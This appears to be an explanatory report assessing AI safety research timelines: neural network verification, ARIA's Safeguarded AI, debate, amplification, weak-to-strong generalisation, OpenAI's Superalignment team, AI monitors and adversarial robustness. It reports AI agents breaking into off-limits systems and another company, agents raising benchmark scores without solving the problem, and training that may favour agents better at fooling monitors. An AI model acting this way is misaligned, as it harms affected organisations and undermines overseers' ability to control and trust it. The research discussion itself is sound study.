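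Many verification problems are easier than the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm starts by ignoring the ReLUs and solving the linear part of the problem. It then uses the bounds it finds to identify neurons that can only be in one mode, and splits the problem into cases only where it must. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes most of the gain in scale to this lazy treatment of ReLUs. The best current tools pass linear formulas through the network, which preserves some relationships that plain ranges lose. If the bounds are still too loose, these tools split cases on a graphics processor.

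### How large a network can anyone verify?

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could verify only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which made up an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original proof attempts took days, and some never finished.

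Those networks are now easy to check. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each. A tool settles a question if it either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the other problems.

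| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft part wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
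| Generated road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verification tools did better on image generators with up to 68 million parameters than on much smaller image classifiers, probably because the generators have only five inputs. A verifier can divide a five-dimensional input space into small regions and bound the network's output on each, but this is infeasible with thousands of dimensions. Language models take long texts as input, so they are among the harder networks to verify.

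The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that has been included since 2022. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, over a thousand times as many. Verifiers have made even less progress with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The people who proposed the competition's image-classifying transformers shrank them to at most 76,000 parameters and three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

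Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems used image classifiers trained with verification in mind. On a standard test with ten classes, the most accurate classifier for small disturbances ($\varepsilon = 2/255$) was right about 85% of the time, and a slightly less accurate one had the highest share of images proved robust, 66%. When the permitted disturbance was four times as large, accuracy fell to about 57% and the proved share to about 35%. Ordinary classifiers easily exceed 90% accuracy on this test, but without any proof of robustness.

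The competition comes closest to chatbot safety with two tiny filters of about 4,000 parameters each. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof must show that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools settled all 1,080 of these properties, and 662 were false. The proofs start from the 30 numbers, so they do not cover the language model that produced them.

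Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its results. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Formal verification works on small networks but has not reached a frontier model. Ladner and colleagues call it "an open problem, despite significant efforts", and there is no well-known forecast of when it would reach large models, so it has no stretch ratio. Some of the demand is commercial. Collins Aerospace supplied the problems about aircraft part wear because regulators must approve any neural network used in a safety-critical aircraft function, which puts this use in the middle grade of payoff. The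 tools solved those problems completely, but this may be due more to the networks' small size than to commercial payoff.

### Proving that an AI's actions are safe

A robustness proof concerns only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. A power-grid controller could be perfectly robust and still cause a blackout. Ruling out a blackout requires a description of the grid as well as the controller.

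Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general recipe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple also wrote, gives an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it is:

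$$P_\omega\big(\exists v : \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v, \omega) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v, \omega)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

The symbol $\omega$ stands for everything the modeller is unsure about, such as the weather or a failing power line. For each possibility, the model simulates events once with the AI in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. The specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

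Finding a proof of such a bound might take a very powerful AI, but checking it takes only a small program that people can inspect. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody needs to trust the AI that found the proof. "Guarantee" can also mean something weaker. After feedback, ARIA broadened its plan to include risk estimates that are only certain to become correct as the amount of computation grows.

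Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that the only way to guarantee control over AI as capable as people is to build it to provably satisfy human requirements, since even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Under their plan, AI would do the proving, and mechanistic interpretability would help turn what networks have learned into code that people can verify. They expected this to become technically feasible "soon", which is too vague to score. The part of the plan that relied on interpretability has run into the trouble described in the previous section, since nobody can yet extract a frontier model's full workings.

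Andrew Dickson replied to this line of work in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that a proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model used to represent it. No one has anything close to a complete set of rules for modeling biology or human society, where many of the most feared harms would occur. Even with perfect rules, a model would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

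Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important and the proof then offers no protection. The best bound on the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times the proved figure.

ARIA's plan contains several partial answers. A world model can include uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to, and a proof can cover the worst case, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. A monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two don't match. ARIA also favoured applications that scientists already understand and that are not too sensitive to starting conditions. Engineers rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft in much the same way.

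These are good answers for an electricity grid, but they help much less with a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, where it is hard even to say what the model should contain. ARIA concedes part of Dickson's point in its later plan, which notes that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

Researchers have proved only modest results. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a safety condition holds everywhere in the modelled world for simple control tasks, each with two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12 questions. Another set concerned a controller for a small drone. Two tools settled all 80 questions about its stability, but the model of the drone's flight was a neural network that only approximated the real dynamics. These results reach the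 first delivery stage, a demonstration on a small case.

### How faster models overtook ARIA's plan

Safeguarded AI was the most ambitious attempt to go further. ARIA's plan, published in February 2024, divided the work into tooling, machine learning and applications. The tooling teams would create a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. The machine-learning team would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. The application teams would use this work in fields such as electricity supply, clinical trials or mobile networks.

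The agency wanted to show by the end of the programme that AI could beat existing practice on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. An admiring Alignment Forum post, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, called the agenda a "moonshot".

Dalrymple also hoped that a good demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside verified systems, which the plan called "gatekeepers". In the plan's simple game-theoretic model, agreeing to wait would not be worth it to them if they thought that safe AI was 30 years away and would earn only 3% of what unrestricted AI could. Dalrymple aimed to lower their estimate of the wait to about 13 years and raise their estimate of the earnings to about 6%.

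Work began in 2024 with a call for mathematicians, for which ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million in the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. In June 2025 the agency invited bids for the £18 million machine-learning award, nearly a third of the programme's £59 million. ARIA attached unusually strict conditions. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class security, and bidders had to show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million. The call also contained dated milestones for the whole programme:

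| Planned result | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning team approves the requirements for the tooling | May 2026 | ARIA never chose a team |
| Narrow the applications to between two and four areas | July 2026 | Replaced by a focus on cybersecurity |
| Theory teams hand over the full modelling language | September 2026 | No result on the programme's page |
| Finish building the tooling | August to September 2027 | Not due |
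| Products ready for use, or real pilots | End of 2027 | ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to produce them |

Bids closed on 1 October 2025, and the programme team dropped the award less than two months later. Dalrymple told ARIA that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He had come to think he would more likely than not select nobody. When he mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

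ARIA then cancelled the applications strand's planned second round, explaining that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original demonstration was meant to show a safer alternative to offering powerful AI as a general chatbot, but this became much less useful once companies were offering such AI anyway. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

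Ammann's new plan, which ARIA published in May 2026, puts the £18 million into tooling. Besides citing the pace of AI progress, Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Its two strands are tooling and applications, and the applications work starts with cybersecurity. The programme still finishes at the end of 2027.

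Faster AI progress made part of the work look unnecessary and left less time for the rest, so the plan did not simply run late. The machine-learning team did not exist, and the final demonstration was not due for another two years. In 2024 Dalrymple was looking for a path to safety that would take less than 15 years. By late 2025 he wanted to make an impact sooner, and preferred information technology to physical infrastructure because it produces results much faster.

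The director, who expects to select nobody, may not have liked the bids. The original plan listed as an open question whether ARIA would attract strong enough applicants for the machine-learning work. The official account, "overtaken by events", comes from the people who made the decision, and it reflects better on them than failing to find a suitable team. Still, it fits METR's measurements, and the agency kept the money in the programme. Both explanations could also be true, because a new non-profit would have had to outdo companies whose models were improving every few months.

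One part of the plan did fail. It depended on powerful actors being willing to hold back their most dangerous AI until verified systems were ready, and by 2026 the agency no longer expected them to become willing in time. This was a political problem that a better proof-checker would not have solved. Lack of revenue does not directly explain the cancellation, since public money was available, but it may help explain why AI companies were unwilling to wait for the safer version.

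Safeguarded AI therefore counts as a redirected programme and gets no stretch ratio. About 72% of the time between the first plan and the end of 2027 has passed. The toolkit could still arrive on schedule, but the programme almost certainly won't have produced a verified AI system running part of the economy by then.

### Using AI to prove ordinary software correct

The programme's new focus has a much better track record. About a decade ago HACMS, a programme at the American military research agency DARPA, built vehicles whose critical software came with mathematical proofs. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). ARIA says such components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

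Proof has spread more slowly through the rest of the software world because it takes so much skilled labour, and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the program. A language model could help by proposing proofs. A small trusted checker accepts or rejects each step, and the model can try again after a rejection. Dalrymple pointed out that it is harder for models to cheat on this task than on ordinary programming tests, because a proof has to cover every case rather than only a few.

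The specification is still a weak point. If a programmer asks for code that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. A person has to notice that it should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Writing a complete specification is far harder for an operating system or a bank's software.

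In November 2025 Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since let applicants choose what to build, inviting teams to make security-critical components ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacks what they build. Some companies already sell AI-written proofs, so this work is also closer to paying customers than gatekeepers were.

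AI has already sped up the development of verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 neural network competition, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, which several universities have developed over years, settled 3,164. Unlike the winner, Vibecheck gave no incorrect results in that track, but nobody has proved that its code is correct.

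Handwritten proofs reached production in the HACMS era, at least for small components. AI might reduce the effort enough to make proofs feasible for large systems, but ARIA calls this a hypothesis to test, and its programme has until the end of 2027 to produce convincing examples. If the programme succeeds, it will make software harder for AI to attack, but it won't make the AI models themselves easier to verify.

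## Has scalable oversight arrived in time for the models it was meant to supervise?

A proof needs a written specification, and nobody can write one for most of what people want from AI systems, such as sound advice or honest research. Developers rely on people's judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

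If reviewers miss some kinds of mistake, training will reward work that merely looks good. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warn in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to deceive or manipulate them. Scalable oversight aims to give reviewers enough help to keep up with the models they supervise. In 2018, researchers published three influential proposals for doing this, none of which set a deadline. The best-known deadline, July 2027, comes from OpenAI's Superalignment plan.

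### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, developers can use an agent's opening answer without holding the debate.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose one agent, Alice, says there are seven. Alice must then say how many of the seven fall in each half of the range. The true counts are four (2, 3, 5 and 7) and two (11 and 13), so at least one of Alice's figures must be false. If Alice says four and three, the other agent, Bob, challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After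 four rounds in all, Alice is left claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge can see that it is divisible by 3. Each round halves the range, so a debate over a million numbers would take only about 20 rounds.

Complexity theory offers a way to describe what the judge gains. Let $H$ be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question $q$. With one AI offering an argument $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ that passes the check?", which make up a class called NP. A debate adds replies, replies to the replies, and so on:

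$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Alice wins if she can make an opening statement $x_0$ that leaves her an answer to every possible reply $x_1$, and so on to the end. With perfect play, the same judge can now settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and his co-authors call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained agents do not play perfectly.

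Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that could see only a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole picture and chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel looked like, so honesty was easier to defend than in an ordinary argument. The researchers left tests with human judges to future work.

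Researchers soon found problems with the theory. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the bad step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed a different problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the original scheme, an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to win. Their new rules let the honest side win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest side can do far more. Theorists were still proposing ways around obfuscated arguments in 2025.

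### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification breaks hard questions into easier ones. A person works with several copies of an AI system that at first knows nothing, and they repeat this procedure:

1. The person receives a question and splits it into simpler questions.
2. Copies of the AI answer the simpler questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
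4. The AI trains on the result, so that it learns to answer the original question directly.

In the early rounds the copies of the AI are useless, and the AI learns only what the person can answer alone. After that, the person can use those simple answers to work out slightly harder ones. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, each of 64 numbers pointed to another, and the AI had to find where a number led after up to 64 steps. To find where 64 steps lead, a person can ask where 32 steps lead, and then where another 32 lead from there.

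The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system that trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program took the person's place in these experiments, so they don't show whether people can break up messy questions, such as whether a research paper is sound, in a way that an AI can learn from.

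Recursive reward modelling uses AI to help people give feedback. A reward model learns to predict how a user would rate a piece of work, so that it can stand in for the user during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each task is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train these systems with ordinary feedback. The novel-writing AI can later help evaluate something harder still.

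This works only if judging work is easier than doing it, and if mistakes don't build up from one generation of helpers to the next. If each generation kept 95% of what the user intended, ten generations would keep only about 60%. Leike and colleagues called this build-up an important open question and hoped that training could be set up to dampen small mistakes. They also wrote that success was not guaranteed, so it would be unfair to treat their proposal as a forecast.

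### Do debates and critiques help the judge?

The first good test of debate with human judges came in 2023, five years after the method was proposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people judged answers to difficult questions about a text they had not read. Two human debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

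Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which the theory predicts if the truth is easier to argue for.

In both experiments, though, the judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't seen the text. A person overseeing a superhuman mathematician could read every page of a proof and still not follow it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of disadvantage, using weak models to judge strong ones. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked information, but when the judge had the same information and was just less able, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

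A debater's style may also sway people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used one plan to fix the facts, evidence and conclusion of each speech, and another to control its style. This is a good way to test whether presentation alone can change a verdict, and the paper's conclusion, as its title states, is that cognitive biases compromise debate. If so, debate would need judges who can resist rhetoric, or rules that limit it.

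Model-written critiques are a simpler relative of recursive reward modelling, in which one AI points out flaws in another's work and a person makes the final decision. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by humans 63% of the time. It also reported some problems that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone. Of the experiments that grew out of the 2018 proposals, this one was closest to daily work, since OpenAI was already paying people to review code written by its models.

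The hardest test is whether a weaker overseer can keep control as the gap between it and the system it supervises grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game and gives the players Elo ratings, as in chess. It estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%. The overseers could use a chain of intermediate systems, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was about 52% for debate, but only 9–14% for the other three games, which included finding a hidden backdoor in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Although these figures come from simplified games, they give little reason to trust a long chain of overseers.

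### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to combine several of these ideas. It wanted to build an AI researcher about as good at alignment as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems. To make that first researcher trustworthy, the team would give people AI help in judging the researcher's work, run automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

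The team's main published result before it broke up concerned a different question, which was what happens when people cannot judge the work even with help. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, used its imperfect answers to train a large model, and then trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

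$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak teacher's answers. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. If the large model only copied its teacher, mistakes included, the PGR would be 0.

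A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training. The teacher's labels may be enough to indicate the task, even if many of them are wrong. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, from 2019. With the weakest teacher it recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the student's confident answers, even when they disagreed with the teacher's.

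The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task that mattered most for alignment. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers were almost no use, though training a series of models of increasing size helped. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for image recognition, where the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. Burns and his co-authors described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

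Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for the superhuman work that the experiment represents. Another weakness is that the large models had learned from text written by people, so human-level answers may have been unusually easy to elicit, and superhuman answers might be much harder.

### What happened to the team and its computing power

The team lasted about ten of its planned 48 months. Its other leader, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. In May 2024 Sutskever's departure became public, Leike resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic to continue the same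 kind of work.

Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the Fortune investigation mentioned earlier, reports that OpenAI reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter and that the team's share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources thought the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

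According to Tech Brew, a more recent New Yorker investigation found that the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

The wording of the pledge, 20% over four years, gave OpenAI some latitude. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or a little at first and most in the fourth year. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to this team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Its total supply has grown a great deal since then, so it may have used as much on alignment as 20% of its 2023 supply, though no outsider can check. But the people OpenAI hired to meet the deadline did not get the resources when they needed them, and that is enough to call the pledge broken for as long as the team existed.

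The four-year goal has seven months to run, and OpenAI will very probably miss it. The goal required convincing the research community, and OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is not convinced. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also thought that a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training was unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

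Leike had expected the team to be mostly done with its automated alignment researcher after three years, by July 2026, if AI capabilities allowed. That date has passed too. AI capabilities were probably sufficient, and by then AI systems were doing some alignment research on their own.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to its own models. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving the best existing methods, using an open model with 4 billion parameters as the student and one with half a billion as the teacher. They reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, perhaps seven times as many as the two people, and cost about $18,000.

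This apparent success for the 2023 plan came on a problem that suited the agents unusually well, because they could submit an idea to a server, get a score, and try again. Anthropic's technical report describes how the agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, and concludes that the hard part of alignment research is now designing good tests. Most of the important questions have no such score, including whether an AI is honest about work that no person understands. If people could reliably grade that, they would have much less need for scalable oversight.

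It is also unclear how far the results carry over to larger models. The Decoder headlined its coverage of the experiment with the claim that the results "vanished in production". In August Anthropic published a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests for common failures, including deception and flattery. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so at least some of the agents' ideas were useful beyond the models they were developed on.

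OpenAI's progress is harder to compare because the company reports on research in general. In a blog post covered by Fortune (2026), it wrote that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours of work.

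Whether Leike's tool arrived on time depends on how much of a researcher's job it had to do. If Anthropic's April experiment counts, the tool took 33 of the 36 months, a stretch ratio of about 0.9. If the tool has to choose its own questions and judge the answers about as well as a person, it has not arrived, and the ratio is at least 1.1. Leike described something close to the second, since the plan called for a "roughly human-level" researcher. Even by that standard, the delay so far is small for such an ambitious project. Strikingly, a rival company produced the closest match to the team's plan.

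### Has oversight arrived under other names?

A defender of the field could fairly object that the focus on debates and PGRs overlooks what developers do every day. According to Pachocki, evaluating a model's actions against written principles and rewarding the model accordingly is a core part of how companies make modern assistants, and the evaluator is usually another AI. This allows oversight of far more training output than human raters could ever read.

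AI systems also monitor other AI systems. OpenAI, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, says the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. In the most serious cases the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

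These graders and monitors have reached the third delivery stage, use in production, but they do less than the 2018 proposals described. In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers improve a person's judgement of each piece of work, whereas an AI grader judges the work itself, and the person only writes the principles and sees a small sample of the results. This saves much labour, but it doesn't show that the grader can judge work that people can't understand.

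Pachocki calls the approach effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. He cites the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems that were plainly off limits.

| Method | Strongest evidence | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Better human judgements on reading questions | Shown on small cases, some with leading models |
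| Amplification | Five toy problems, with a program in place of the person | Shown on small cases |
| Recursive reward modelling | AI critiques that help people review code | Working on a leading model, in a simple form |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Good results on language tasks, poor ones on human preferences | Partly working on a leading model |
| Automated alignment research | Nearly all of the gap recovered on small models | Shown on small cases |
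| AI graders and monitors | Routine use in training and on agents | Used in production |

Nothing in the table is reliable enough to depend on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate: that the AI had become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the AI would stay honest once in use, and that the remaining mistakes would be tolerable. The sketch also lists problems that researchers would have to solve before anyone could make this argument about a real system.

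OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their written reasoning, which it tries not to train directly so that the models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki confirms that this method, one of the main tools in use, is becoming less dependable. Training can also weaken monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, asked what happens when a monitor stops an agent during training. If training continues with the agents that weren't caught, it may favour those that are better at fooling the monitor. OpenAI replied that it was trying to be careful about this but still had details to work out.

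Oversight came too late for the models of mid-2026. OpenAI had good monitors but had not applied them to all its training runs, and it extended them only after its agents had broken into another company. It then slowed some of its training to strengthen security and monitoring, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. If he is right, delays in oversight will increasingly delay models too, giving developers a commercial reason to work on oversight faster.

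## Have models become as hard to fool as researchers expected?

The AI graders and monitors that developers use for oversight are neural networks, which can be fooled. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. An input chosen to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example.

Whether a model counts as robust depends on the threat model, a set of assumptions about what attackers want, what they may change, how much they know about the system and how many tries they get. A defence that works under one threat model may fail under another. Brown, Carlini and colleagues point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly.

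### Training on the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which amounts to a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change an attacker makes, and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the network $f_\theta$ is. The inner part finds the change that gives the highest loss without moving any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part finds the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of this highest loss. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

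Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results. If every value can shift by 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst combination of shifts moves the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, which is nearly 1. An image whose total was 0.5 on the right side of the dividing line would end up on the wrong side.

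In this example the worst case has an exact formula, but in a deep network nobody can calculate it quickly. Trainers approximate it with a short search, usually of ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Because the search can miss the most harmful change, adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, unlike the proofs that verifiers produce for small networks.

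### What researchers hoped for around 2018

Most early defences did not last. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past six completely and a seventh in part. Many had seemed strong only because they interfered with the usual tests.

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google, responded by proposing a contest with a much harder standard. Defenders would submit a program that labels pictures as a bird or a bicycle. The program could decline to answer when unsure, but it had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers would see all its code and could submit any picture, provided every human judge agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake would disqualify the program. The first program to go 90 days without one would win half the prize pool.

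A child could do this task, and existing classifiers already got ordinary test pictures right. The people who proposed the contest acknowledged that one might conclude from the field's limited progress that the goal was hopeless. They disagreed, but they gave no date by which they expected a winner and left the size of the prize open. The main contest was to start only after researchers had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The organisers do not appear to have announced a winner of the 90-day prize.

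DARPA, the agency behind HACMS, had a more definite schedule. DARPA (2019) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop "a new generation of defenses". Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), however, quotes the agency's view that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because defences might prove much harder to develop than attacks. DARPA's *GARD* page lists three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack instead of particular ones, and more realistic ways to test them.

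Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described the work as a four-year effort. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* reported the award in April 2020, so the team's work was due to end around April 2024. The programme delivered its testing tools within that time:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences
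- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that existed before GARD and that, according to DARPA (2021), the programme was working to turn into a standard
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing object detectors against physical attacks
- a collection of deliberately simple defences from Google for researchers to practise on

In March 2024 DARPA handed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's list of results includes no defence that works against broad categories of attack. If such a defence was due when GARD's four years ended, the stretch ratio for that aim is already at least 1.7. Most of what GARD produced helps people identify weak defences, which was badly needed but was the easier part of the plan.

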